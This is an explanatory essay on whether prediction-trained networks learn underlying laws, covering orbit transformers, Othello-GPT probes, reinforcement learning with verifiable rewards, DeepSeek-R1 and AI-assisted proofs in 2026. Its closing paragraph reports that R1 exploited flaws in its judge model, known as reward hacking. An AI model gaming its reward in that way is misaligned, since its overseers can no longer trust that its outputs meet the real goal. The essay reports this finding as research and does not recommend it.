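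The ability to do research mathematics was harder to predict, because earlier models had solved almost no open problems, so there was no trend to extend. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture about distances between points that Paul Erdős had made in 1946. In August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (2026) presented ten more results, each solving or making substantial progress on a long-standing problem. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted by Mowshowitz, said that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which point on OpenAI's scale. Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" between 0.68 and 0.70, but nobody can tell from such a general forecast what a model in that range will be able to do.

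Two models with the same loss can also differ in capability. Lorica points to GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a general index of capability, a difference due largely to reinforcement learning. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an extreme example. A model that could never output the letter Z could still be extremely capable, but it would have an infinite loss on any text containing a Z because it would give that letter a probability of zero.

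A model can reach a low loss in very different ways. It might give "85" a probability of 0.99 because it can add or because it has memorized that sum, and the loss on familiar sums would be the same. The difference appears only on cases unlike the training data, such as GPT-3's five-digit additions.

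## A network trained on planetary orbits: does good prediction bring understanding?

It is hard to check how a model reaches its predictions about text, because nobody can write down the rules that produced a web page. Planetary orbits make this easier, because physicists know the law behind them. The study of orbits also includes a famous example of the difference between predicting and explaining.

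In the early seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler found that each planet moves in an ellipse, with the sun at one of the two points, called foci, that define its shape. An astronomer who has the right ellipse can work out where Mars will be years from now. But the ellipse doesn't explain why Mars follows it, and it is no help with a falling apple. Later in the century, Isaac Newton explained the ellipses by a force between any two bodies,

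F = G m₁m₂ / r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. At twice the distance, the pull is a quarter as strong. Newton derived Kepler's ellipses from this law and the laws of motion, and the same equations also cover apples, tides and cannonballs.

A network that predicts orbits well might have learned something like Kepler's curves or something like Newton's law. Researchers would call the second a world model, which *Beyond World Models* (2025) defines as internal representations that track objects, their states and the rules by which those states change.

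### Accurate orbits, no law of gravity

*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested this with simulated solar systems. Each had one to ten planets and a star with between half and five times the sun's mass. The data contained only positions, recorded weekly in half of the systems and every six months in the other half. The researchers turned positions into tokens by dividing each axis of the map into 7,000 bins, each about 2 million km wide.

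They then trained a transformer to predict the next position, just as a language model predicts the next word. It had 109 million parameters, about as many as the smallest version of GPT-2, and was trained on 20 billion tokens from 10 million solar systems. On new solar systems, its predictions had an R² above 0.9999. Its squared error for the next position was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from assuming the planet hadn't moved. At 100 steps ahead, it was still roughly 1,000 times smaller.

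If the network had learned Newton's law, it should need only a few examples to predict forces. Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned it on the planets of our own solar system, giving it the correct force at 1 per cent of the positions, and its predictions for the rest were poor. They then fine-tuned it to predict the strength of the force in thousands of systems with one planet each, and applied symbolic regression to its predictions. This is a computer search for a short formula that fits a set of numbers. They repeated the search on five random samples of solar systems, which they call galaxies:

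| Source of the predictions | Formula found |
|---|---|
| Newton's law | F ∝ m₁m₂ / r² |
| Network, galaxy 1 | F ∝ [sin(1 / sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45] / (1/r + m₂) |
| Network, galaxy 2 | F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)) |
| Network, galaxy 3 | F ∝ cos(sin(0.48 / m₁)) |
| Network, galaxy 4 | F ∝ sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| Network, galaxy 5 | F ∝ cos(cos(e^m₂)) |

The formulas for galaxies 2, 3 and 5 don't contain the distance, and their values can only range from 0.54 to 1. In reality, the sun pulls about 6,000 times as hard on a kilogram of Mercury as on a kilogram of Neptune.

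When Vafa and colleagues replaced the network with a simple program that had access to the true masses, positions and velocities, the search returned Newton's law for all five samples, so the search itself works. But the five formulas it found for the network don't mean that the network contains five laws. If the network's predictions follow no short formula, the search will return whatever happens to fit each sample. Vafa and colleagues claim only that the network behaves as if it used a different law for each sample.

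The planets in the solar systems have almost no effect on stars thousands of times heavier, which may have made the task too hard. Vafa and colleagues therefore trained another network on pairs of bodies with similar masses. This produced the force law F ∝ m₁/e^r, which is simpler but still wrong.

### The inductive bias probe

The force test checks for one law. Vafa and colleagues also developed a more general method, the inductive bias probe, which measures how a network tends to generalize when it has little data on a new task.

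In one example, a counter starts at position 1 on a line with five positions, and each token moves it one step left or right or leaves it in place. A network learns to predict the next token in long sequences of these moves. The true state is the counter's current position, regardless of the moves that led there.

The researchers toss a coin for each position to label it 0 or 1, and fine-tune the network on 100 sequences with these labels. They record its answers for other sequences, then start again from the pretrained network with new coin tosses. Four rounds might look like this:

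| Round | Right, right, left (position 2) | Stay, right, stay (position 2) | Right, right, right (position 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

"Right, right, left" and "stay, right, stay" end at the same position, so the network should always give them the same answer, but it does so in three rounds out of four. "Right, right, left" and "right, right, right" end at different positions, which coin tosses should label differently about half the time, as happens here. The probe needs both comparisons because a network that always answered 0 would score perfectly on the same-position comparison.

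Vafa and colleagues ran 100 rounds and rescaled both scores so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. They did the same for Othello, a board game in which two players place black and white discs on an 8-by-8 board. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. The input is the list of moves so far, and the state is the resulting board.

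| Network | Same state, same answer | Different states, different answers |
|---|---|---|
| Line, transformer | 0.48 | 0.68 |
| Line, LSTM | 0.78 | 0.92 |
| Othello, transformer | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| Othello, transformer without pretraining | 0.71 | 0.84 |

The LSTM is an older type of network that updates a running memory one token at a time, which suits the task of tracking a counter as it moves along a line. In both this task and Othello, every pretrained network's top prediction was a legal move at least 99 per cent of the time. Yet pretraining on 20 million games made the transformer no more likely to treat identical boards alike, and more likely to confuse different ones.

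The transformer was more likely to confuse two different boards, giving them the same answer, if they allowed the same legal moves. This makes sense given how it was trained. Two boards with the same legal moves call for the same prediction, so telling them apart wouldn't lower the loss at that point.

For the orbits, the state is a set of masses, relative positions and velocities. The researchers replaced the coin tosses with numbers calculated from that state. The network often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for similar states.

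Vafa and colleagues also fine-tuned the Othello transformer to judge which colour had more discs on the board. It was right 95.6 per cent of the time, compared with 75.4 per cent for the same network without pretraining. Much of what it had learned from predicting moves therefore helped with this new task, even though the probe's scores were poor.

### Othello-GPT: a board inside the network

Earlier experiments on Othello had suggested the opposite. Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves in *Emergent World Representations* (2022). Each move was one of 60 tokens, and nothing in the data indicated that the tokens were squares on a board. The network's top prediction was illegal 0.01 per cent of the time. To rule out memorisation, they trained another copy without the quarter of all possible games that begin with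 one particular opening move. Its error rate was still only 0.02 per cent.

They then trained a small classifier to predict from Othello-GPT's internal numbers whether each square was empty, black or white. It misclassified about 1.7 per cent of squares. The same kind of classifier, trained on the internal numbers of a network with random parameters, misclassified about 26 per cent.

A network might contain this information without using it. To test this, Li and colleagues changed the network's internal numbers until the classifier's output for one square switched, for instance from white to black. They left the list of moves unchanged and let the network finish its calculation. Its predictions then fitted the edited board, with an average of 0.12 wrong or missing moves per position, compared with 2.68 if it had ignored the edit. Editing worked just as well for boards that no legal game can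 reach, so the network had learned a rule that also covers positions far outside its training data.

The classifier in this experiment was a small neural network, so it may have partly reconstructed the board itself. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) showed that a classifier limited to weighted sums can read the board if the discs are labelled suitably. It got 75 per cent of squares right when the labels were "black" and "white", but 99.6 per cent when they were "mine" and "yours", from the point of view of the player about to move. The rules are the same for both players, so a network that stores the board this way doesn't have to learn them twice. Nanda and colleagues could flip a disc in the network's stored board just by adding a fixed list of numbers to its internal ones.

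They also found signs of shortcuts. Late in the game, the network often worked out the legal moves in an earlier layer than it worked out the complete board. Few squares are empty at that stage of the game, and most of them are legal moves, so the network can predict moves without the whole board. But editing its internal representation of the board still changed the predictions, so it seems to use several methods at once.

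The result holds for other networks too. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) found the board layout in seven language models, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, after they were trained on Othello moves. *What Do World Models Learn in RL?* (2026) reports similar results for two networks that simulate the video games Breakout and Pong. Nearly linear classifiers could read the state of the game from these networks, and edits confirmed that the networks used that information.

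### Why the two methods disagree

Li, Nanda and their colleagues studied how a network does the task it was trained for, while Vafa and colleagues studied what it carries over to a new task after 100 examples. A network that tracks the board also holds other information, such as how many moves have been played and which moves are legal. After fine-tuning, the network can base its answers on the board or any of these, because gradient descent will use whatever fits the examples most easily. A network can therefore use an accurate representation of the board to find legal moves and still not rely on it for a new task.

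Each method also has weaknesses. A classifier can find information that plays no part in the predictions. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) found that the board could be read from a one-layer Othello network that wasn't using it to choose moves, while in a four-layer network the board did affect the moves. A classifier can also miss information stored in an unexpected form, as the difference between "black" and "mine" shows. Vafa and colleagues' probe avoids both problems because it only compares answers.

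But the probe's scores depend on how much fine-tuning data it uses. With 10 examples instead of 100, the Othello transformer's score for treating identical boards alike rises from 0.70 to 0.86, and its score for telling different boards apart falls from 0.62 to 0.36. With 500 examples, the scores are 0.58 and 0.85. Such scores are useful for comparing networks under the same conditions, but no single pair measures how much of a world model a network has.

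Some evidence suggests that a readable state helps with later learning. In *Better World Models Can Lead to Better Post-Training Performance* (2025), transformers learned to solve Rubik's Cubes, some after extra training on how moves change the cube. The more accurately a classifier could read the cube's state from a network after this training, the more the network improved with reinforcement learning. However, these networks had been trained directly on the cube's states, whereas Othello-GPT learned to represent the board from moves alone.

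### Three design choices

In February 2026, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues looked inside the orbit network and traced its failure to three design choices (*From Kepler to Newton*).

The bins are one of them. Each bin is a token that starts with its own random list of numbers, so neighbouring bins are initially no more alike than bins on opposite sides of the solar system. The network has to learn from data which ones are close together. Liu and colleagues looked for the weighted sum of each bin's numbers that best matched its true position, and the best one had an R² of about 0.86. When they used it to plot a circular orbit, the circle broke up into four blurred clouds.

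Liu and colleagues argue that a network without a good map can't calculate distances, let alone forces. But the network's predictions were so accurate that it must have had more precise information about positions somewhere. They acknowledge that it could store the map in a form that a weighted sum doesn't capture.

In smaller experiments on simple waves, they measured how the map depends on the number of bins V and the number of training tokens D:

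1 − R² ≈ 0.52 × V^1.33 / D^1.15.

By this formula, doubling the number of bins makes the map's error 2.5 times as large, and compensating for that takes 2.2 times as much data. The improvement slowed at large amounts of data, so more data alone may not fix a map with 7,000 bins.

Vafa and colleagues found that bins worked better than giving the network the coordinates as ordinary numbers and training it on squared error. Liu and colleagues found that with ordinary numbers, small errors grew because the network feeds each prediction back in as input for the next. The predicted planets eventually fell into the sun or flew off to infinity. Bins limit this growth by rounding every prediction to one of a fixed set of positions.

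They solved this by adding random noise to the past positions during training, so that the network learned to predict well from slightly wrong inputs. With the right amount of noise, ordinary coordinates gave better predictions than bins at every amount of data tested. The network got better at following ellipses but still didn't learn Newton's law.

### A memory of two positions

The remaining choice was the length of the network's memory. Newton's laws need very little history, because for small time steps, the next position follows from the last two:

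next = 2 × current − previous + (time step)² × acceleration.

The first two terms continue the motion in a straight line, and gravity supplies the acceleration. Suppose a planet orbits at distance 1, in units where the acceleration there is also 1, and the time step is 0.2. One step ago it was at (0.980, −0.199), and now it is at (1, 0). A straight line would take it to (1.020, 0.199). Gravity pulls it towards the sun by 0.2² × 1 = 0.040, so it ends up at (0.980, 0.199). This matches the true position to three decimal places.

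A network that receives only two positions can easily continue the straight line, so what it has left to learn is the pull of gravity. With 100 positions it has another option, which is to fit an ellipse to all of them and follow the curve. Liu and colleagues trained networks with both memory lengths and looked for weighted sums of their internal numbers that matched either the force or the measurements of the ellipse:

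| Positions in memory | R² for the force | R² for the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

The network's method was close to Newton's when it had a short memory and close to Kepler's when it had a long one. The longer memory also produced more accurate predictions, because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to an error in any one of them. Training for accuracy alone would therefore favour Kepler's method.

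### Rescue, or a need for built-in assumptions?

The result can support either side. Liu and colleagues never gave the network a formula for gravity. Their changes amount to assuming that nearby places are similar, that small errors shouldn't ruin a forecast, and that the recent past is enough to predict what comes next. These assumptions hold for much of physics and were enough for a standard transformer to represent forces accurately. The result makes it hard to argue that networks trained to predict can learn only surface patterns.

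However, Liu and colleagues chose a memory of two positions because they already knew the form of Newton's equations. A scientist studying an unknown system wouldn't know the right memory length, and choosing the one that gave the most accurate predictions would mean choosing the wrong one. *From Kepler to Newton* states in its conference abstract that without such assumptions the correct model is "impossible to learn". The evidence doesn't support a claim that strong, because it covers only one kind of task and a limited range of networks.

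The Newtonian network also passed an easier test than the one the original network had failed. Liu and colleagues showed that the force could be read from it, but they didn't fine-tune it on forces and check which law it assumed. They also didn't edit the force to see whether the predictions changed, as Li and colleagues had done with the Othello board. All their planets orbited stars of the same mass, so the network couldn't learn how force depends on mass. If the stars had different masses, the network could work out from two positions how fast a planet was moving, but it would need at least a third position to work out how strongly the star was pulling it.

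Other successes with orbits depend on similar help. Vafa and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Lemos and colleagues in which a network recovered Newton's law of gravity, but its design already included Newton's laws of motion. In September 2026, *JEPA-Anything* reported that a network trained to predict simulated orbits, without physical labels, had learned how a planet's orbital frequency depends on the size of its orbit. The frequency was proportional to the size to the power −1.4991, impressively close to the true exponent of −1.5. But this relation is one of Kepler's laws, which describes a pattern in planets' motion without explaining it. Under this law, a planet in an orbit four times as large takes eight times as long to go round.

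Ziming Liu interprets the results differently in *Transformers don't learn Newton's laws?*, arguing that several world models can fit the same data equally well and that the original network had learned Kepler's. People similarly catch a ball by continuing its curve, without solving equations. On this view, the network didn't learn Newton's law because predicting orbits never required it. Ellipses don't help with chaotic motion, so a network trained on many kinds of motion would be more likely to learn the general law. The link between prediction and compression suggests the same. A list of ellipses is a short enough description for planets alone, but a single law is shorter than separate rules for planets, pendulums and cannonballs. Neither team trained a network on such a mixture, so these experiments don't test the idea.

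### From small networks to language models

The orbit network is a counterexample to the claim that learning to predict accurately always leads a model to learn the underlying law. It doesn't show what would happen in a much larger model trained on far more varied data. A language model's training text, for example, includes Newton's law itself and thousands of worked problems that use it.

Vafa and colleagues ran a small test on three language models from 2025. For each of five solar systems, they supplied 450 positions of a planet and the strength of the force at ten of them, without mentioning that these values were forces. The models had to fill in the rest. The formulas that fitted their answers appear in the July 2025 version of *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*:

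| Model | Formula found |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's o3 | F ∝ m₁ |
| Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 | F ∝ 1 / (m₂ − 0.50) |
| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro | F ∝ m₁ |

None of the formulas contains the distance, but anyone who thinks of Newton's law can solve the task from one known value. In the sample prompt, the value is 0.0000291 when the planet is at (−26.06, −7.01). The squared distance from the sun there is 728, and multiplying the two gives 0.0212. At the last position the squared distance is 657, so the missing value should be 0.0212 / 657 = 0.0000323. The law was certainly in the models' training data, but their answers mostly didn't follow it.

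The formulas make the failure look somewhat worse than it was, because in three of the five systems the force hardly changed over the recorded period, and a formula that leaves out distance can fit such data fairly well. The test was also very small, and all three models are now old. Vafa said in MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* that "there seems to be a long way to go", even for basic mechanics.

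*DiscoverPhysics* (Wiemann, Smith and colleagues, May 2026) describes a more demanding test, which uses 22 simulated worlds whose laws differ from ours so that a model can't just recall the answer. In some worlds gravity fades faster with distance than it does in ours, and others contain invisible particles or forces that change over time. A language model chooses where to place test particles and how fast they move, receives slightly noisy measurements of their paths, and can run several rounds of experiments. It then submits a written explanation and a program that predicts the motion. The model passes if the program's error is below 10 per cent of the natural variation in the paths and the explanation scores at least 0.9 out of 1 on a marking scheme written by experts.

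The best of eleven models passed about half of the worlds. They did much better than the orbit network, which never arrived at a sensible law, but, unlike the network, they could choose their own experiments, state a hypothesis, fit it to the measurements and revise it.

The model with the most accurate predictions still didn't give the best explanations, and it gained less from additional experiments. Wiemann and colleagues interpret this as a tendency to fit the data without revising the underlying idea. Even the strongest models consistently failed in worlds where they had to infer something they couldn't observe, such as a hidden kind of particle or an extra dimension. More capable models have come out since May, and they can probably succeed in more than half of the worlds.

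## Language models trained on checkable problems: what is added to pattern learning

After pretraining, a language model imitates text, including its errors. In the training text, a hard problem may be followed by a wrong answer, a joke or the next problem, and the model lowers its loss during pretraining by giving each of these a realistic probability. To train the model to solve problems, companies add a stage in which a program checks the model's answers and gradient descent makes the correct ones more probable. The objective for AlphaGo's second network changed in the same way, from matching human moves to winning.

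The method, called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, needs problems whose answers a program can check. In mathematics, the program compares the model's final number with the known answer. In programming, it runs the model's code on test cases.

### One step of training

For example, a model is given the problem "How many whole numbers from 1 to 1,000 are divisible by 3 or 5?" It writes eight answers with full working, which differ because the program draws each token at random according to the model's probabilities. Two end with 467, which is correct. The other six are wrong. Some end with 533 because they count the multiples of 15 twice.

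Each right answer earns a reward of 1 and each wrong answer 0, so the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433. Each answer then gets the weight

(reward − average reward) / standard deviation,

which is 0.75 / 0.433 = +1.73 for the right answers and −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58 for the wrong ones. Gradient descent treats each right answer like a passage of training text, but with a step 1.73 times the normal size. For the wrong answers it takes a step 0.58 times the normal size in the opposite direction, which makes them less probable.

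Every token in an answer gets the same weight, so a pointless detour in a right answer also becomes more probable. But detours occur in wrong answers too, and over thousands of problems their positive and negative weights roughly cancel. The step of subtracting the multiples of 15 occurs mostly in right answers, so its probability keeps rising.

The weights depend on how hard the problem is for the model:

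| Right answers out of 8 | Weight of each right answer | Weight of each wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

A rare success has the largest effect. But if all eight answers are wrong, none is better than the average, and the model learns nothing from the problem. The method can only reinforce solutions the model already finds occasionally.

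### DeepSeek-R1

The Chinese company DeepSeek documented the method in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). It took a language model with 671 billion parameters, pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens, and trained it on problems in mathematics, programming and logic. In each step the model wrote 16 answers to each of 32 problems, so over 10,400 steps it wrote about 5.3 million answers. The reward had two equally weighted parts, one for a right final answer and one for keeping the working separate from the answer, and did not depend on what the working contained. DeepSeek kept training stable by limiting how far a single step could shift the model and applying a small penalty for drifting from a recent version of itself.

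DeepSeek measured progress on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong school students in which every answer is a number. The model's accuracy rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent, well above the average human contestant. Using the most common answer from several attempts at each problem raised it to 86.7 per cent. The model's written working grew steadily longer during training, although the reward didn't depend on length. It included more checks of earlier steps and more attempts at other methods, and at one point the word "wait" suddenly became much more common.

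This model, R1-Zero, sometimes mixed English and Chinese in the same solution and was poor at following instructions. DeepSeek also trained the final version, R1, on readable conversations and human preferences. This extra training hardly changed the AIME score, which ended at 79.8 per cent, but it raised the score on a test of following instructions from 46.6 to 83.3. Rewarding the model for keeping to one language made it slightly less accurate.

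### New abilities, or easier access to old ones?

DeepSeek concluded that pretrained models already have "substantial potential for complex reasoning tasks". The web pages used to pretrain its model contained a lot of mathematics and code, as well as many answers written by OpenAI's models, so the model had seen plenty of worked reasoning before reinforcement learning began. Raschka similarly says that pretraining supplies knowledge and later training lets the model access it. Pachocki goes further and holds that most other methods merely harness the intelligence that comes from training a predictor.

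The best-known test of this view comes from Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They used a measure called pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^k. Suppose a test has only two problems:

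| | Success rate on problem A | Success rate on problem B | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 10% | 2% | 6% | 99.7% |
| After reinforcement learning | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

The trained model is far better if it gets one attempt, but the original can solve more of the problems if it gets 256.

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and problems with pictures, mostly using open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. The trained models solved more problems when allowed only a few attempts, but the original models overtook them when allowed tens or hundreds. In one training run, accuracy on a single attempt rose from 26.1 to 42.5 per cent, while the share of problems solved within 256 attempts fell.

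With so many attempts, a model might reach the right number by luck. Yue and colleagues therefore read the working for the hardest problems in a set of school mathematics, those that a model answered correctly in less than 5 per cent of attempts. The original model answered 25 of these correctly at least once, and produced at least one valid solution for 24 of them. The trained model produced valid solutions for 23 of its 25. Luck is also unlikely to explain success in programming, where code has to pass a whole set of tests.

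They also measured the probability that the original model assigned to the trained model's solutions. It was about as high as for the solutions the original model was most likely to write itself. This suggests that training selected from solutions the original model could already write instead of adding new ones, but the check covered only two problems.

Small models can get past this limit by learning from a larger model's solutions. After a small model was trained on solutions written by the much larger DeepSeek-R1, it solved more problems than the original model, however many attempts both were allowed. The limit therefore seems to come from training a model only on its own answers.

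The training weights may explain this. If a model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, a group of 16 answers includes a correct one only 1.6 per cent of the time, so the model almost never learns from that problem. Training on easier problems also makes the model's usual methods more likely and unusual ones less likely. Less varied output is only part of the explanation, though, because when Yue and colleagues raised the trained model's temperature until its answers were as varied as the original model's, it still solved fewer problems.

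### Longer training, more attempts and a better order

Yue and colleagues tested the methods of early 2025 and left open whether larger-scale training would change the result. In *ProRL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) at the chip company Nvidia trained a model for much longer than usual. They report that the trained model found strategies that the original model didn't reach even under extensive sampling.

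A follow-up, *Scaling Up RL* (2025), reports gains of 14.7 per cent in mathematics, 13.9 per cent in programming and 54.8 per cent in logic puzzles over the 1.5-billion-parameter starting model. These gains alone don't settle the dispute, because Yue and colleagues also found large improvements in average accuracy. The only evidence of a new ability is success on problems that the original model never solves.

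Longer training eventually stopped helping. Nvidia recommends sampling more answers per problem when that happens, which fits the explanation above. If a model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, sampling 512 answers instead of 16 gives it about a 40 per cent chance of producing at least one right answer. In Nvidia's experiments, the share of problems that produced a useful mix of right and wrong answers rose from 41 to 62 per cent.

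The order of the problems may matter too. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) responds to Yue and colleagues' title, arguing that a planned sequence of problems can take a model beyond its original limits. After practising on easier problems, a model may succeed once in 50 attempts at a problem it could not solve before, and it can then start learning from that problem. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025), however, argues that reinforcement learning can narrow the range of problems a model can solve. Both effects are possible, depending on the problems and how the training samples them.

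For long solutions, the distinction between a new ability and better access to an old one matters less. Suppose a proof has 1,000 steps and a model gets each step right with probability 0.99. It completes the proof about once in 23,000 attempts, so in a test with 1,024 attempts the problem would almost certainly count as unsolvable. If training raises the probability per step to 0.999, the model completes a proof it almost never completed before in 37 per cent of attempts, without having learned any new kind of step. Conversely, Yue and colleagues point out that with an astronomical number of attempts, even random tokens would spell out a correct solution. Whether an ability was "already there" therefore depends on how many attempts one allows.

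### What the loss record adds

OpenAI's loss figures also help separate the two stages, because they describe models before any reinforcement learning. The loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although the finished models became far more capable. Mowshowitz concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from later training and the shift to models that write out their reasoning. So large a gain is hard to explain unless most of it came from later training.

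Later training alone was not enough for research mathematics, however. According to a Chinese news report, 虎嗅网's *留给人类的时间不多了，AI领域2027年或迎来“雪崩式”加速* (2026), OpenAI had been trying its models on open problems for more than a year before they began solving one after another, when pretraining loss was about 0.76. Reinforcement learning also improved during that time, so the timing doesn't prove that the lower loss was the cause, but it does suggest that better pretraining made reinforcement learning more effective.

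For open models, outsiders can measure both stages. Vladimir Ivanov did so for 19 reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, with 8 billion to a trillion parameters. Ivanov (2026), in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, fitted the formula

capability = a + b × loss before later training + c × release date,

where capability is a score that the research organisation Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks. The constant c came out at 6.9 points a year. If two models predict text equally well and one appears a year after the other, the later one should therefore score 6.9 points higher. The best open models improved by 13.3 points a year overall, so about half of that rate (52 per cent, with a plausible range of 35 to 75) remains when the loss stays fixed.

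Ivanov measured the loss on text published after all the models' training data ended, and got similar results with web pages, code and a mixture of other material. This partly answers Toby Ord's objection that measuring loss on code favors recent models, which train on more code. But reinforcement learning may not account for all of the 6.9 points, because developers also train models on solutions from stronger models and let them reason for longer. Ivanov cautions that the estimate may not apply to the leading companies' closed models, particularly if a limit on loss made later training their only way to improve.

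### Open problems in mathematics

In 2026, language models trained with both pretraining and reinforcement learning produced mathematical results that no person had achieved. The results differ in how people checked them and in how much people helped the models.

The unit distance conjecture concerns how many pairs among a given number of points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. Four points at the corners of a unit square give four such pairs, while four points that form two unit equilateral triangles with a shared side give five. In 1946 Paul Erdős conjectured that for large numbers of points, the number of pairs can grow only slightly faster than the number of points. In May an internal OpenAI model proved that the number of pairs can grow faster than Erdős conjectured. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, as The Decoder reports in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of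 automated reasoning...* (2026).

Tier 4 of Epoch AI's FrontierMath benchmark contains its hardest problems. The best model solved about 5 per cent of them when the tier appeared in July 2025. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on a revised version and solved the last problem that no AI had solved before, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Each problem has a known answer, which makes checking simple but also means that the score measures skill at very hard problems, not discovery.

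The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, limits how irregularly the prime numbers can be spread. There are about 37.6 billion primes below a trillion, and the hypothesis implies that the standard estimate of that number is off by no more than about 1.1 million. Anthropic reports that in August, Claude failed to prove the hypothesis but found a lesser result about Riemann's zeta function. On 20 November, Anthropic's mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the hypothesis that he and Claude had found together. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge first had the search explore a simpler setting, then moved it to another that seemed to allow two ideas to be combined. By Alpöge's account, Claude made a key suggestion towards the end of the argument.

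Alpöge released the proof as about 17 million lines in Lean, a programming language for proofs. It would fill more than 250,000 pages, according to Harrison Dupré's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He’s Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude* (2026). Nobody has to read them to know that the proof is correct, because Lean's small core program accepts a line only if it follows from earlier ones by fixed rules of logic. Two independent verifiers also accepted the proof, according to Radar Digital's *Claude and the Riemann hypothesis* (2026).

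Lean can't check whether a formal statement means what people think it means. If someone defined "prime" so that 1 counted as a prime, Lean would accept a valid proof about the wrong numbers. A person has to compare the statement and its definitions with the original problem, which takes far less work than reading the proof. The organisations behind Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, did this for the Riemann hypothesis and confirmed the result the day after the announcement.

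Three days after Alpöge's announcement came two proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture that the computer scientist Leslie Valiant made in 1979. It concerns two quantities that can be calculated from a square table of numbers. For the table with rows a, b and c, d,

determinant = ad − bc, permanent = ad + bc.

Larger tables have more products, but the two quantities still differ only in their signs. The signs allow a shortcut for the determinant, so a computer can calculate it quickly even for a big table. Valiant conjectured that the permanent has no such shortcut, meaning that the number of additions and multiplications needed to calculate it eventually outgrows any fixed power of the table's size. For more than 40 years, nobody had proved that calculating the permanent of a table with m rows needs more than roughly m² log m steps, according to 凤凰网's *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026).

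Anthropic published its proof first, in a 70-page paper that names Claude as the only author, along with 73,000 lines of Lean code. Less than four hours later, OpenAI published a proof that used a different approach and had about 440,000 lines of Lean. Both proofs passed Lean's checks. The result doesn't settle the more famous question of whether P equals NP, because ordinary computers can manipulate zeros and ones in ways that additions and multiplications alone do not allow (Naru News, *What is the VP ≠ VNP conjecture*, 2026).

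### Do these models only recombine what people wrote?

The 2026 results show that language models can produce knowledge that their sources lack. No text contained a proof of VP ≠ VNP, and the result on unit distances contradicted the prevailing opinion, which agreed with Erdős. These results refute the stronger version of a common criticism, that language models can only recombine what people have written. The weaker version, that their proofs use known concepts and techniques, may well be true, but it is also true of most human mathematics and sets no obvious limit on what a model can prove.

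Imitation alone would not explain this. The chess networks of Zhang and colleagues outplayed the players they learned from by averaging away mistakes, but averaging failed attempts at a proof does not produce a proof. With a checker, a model can propose thousands of arguments, most of them wrong, and the checker picks out a correct one even if nobody knew it beforehand. The rules of Go served as the checker in AlphaGo Zero's training.

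The four results vary in strength as evidence. The FrontierMath problems already had answers, and Alpöge's guidance makes it hard to say how much of the Riemann proof is due to the model. The unit distance and VP ≠ VNP proofs are clearer cases. None of the results shows how much reinforcement learning contributed compared with pretraining or the computing power the models used while searching.

### Where no program can mark the answer

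Even in mathematics, a checker tests only part of what people want. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. It calls the new proof historic but is withholding the prize until mathematicians understand and broadly accept it, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Clay Institute says Anthropic's Riemann proof is historic but withholds $1 million* (2026). Lean accepts a valid proof even if people can't read it, and R1-Zero's reward was likewise the same whether or not its working mixed two languages.

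No program can decide whether an essay or a business plan is right. DeepSeek therefore trained a second model, the judge, on 66,000 pairs of answers to predict which answer in a pair is better, and rewarded R1 for answers that the judge scored highly. DeepSeek kept the better and worse answers similar in length across the dataset so that the judge wouldn't simply learn to prefer long ones. Even so, it used these rewards only in the last 400 of 1,700 training steps, because with more steps R1 tended to exploit flaws in the judge, which researchers call reward hacking. A program that checks maths answers is much harder to exploit, so training with it can go on for far longer.

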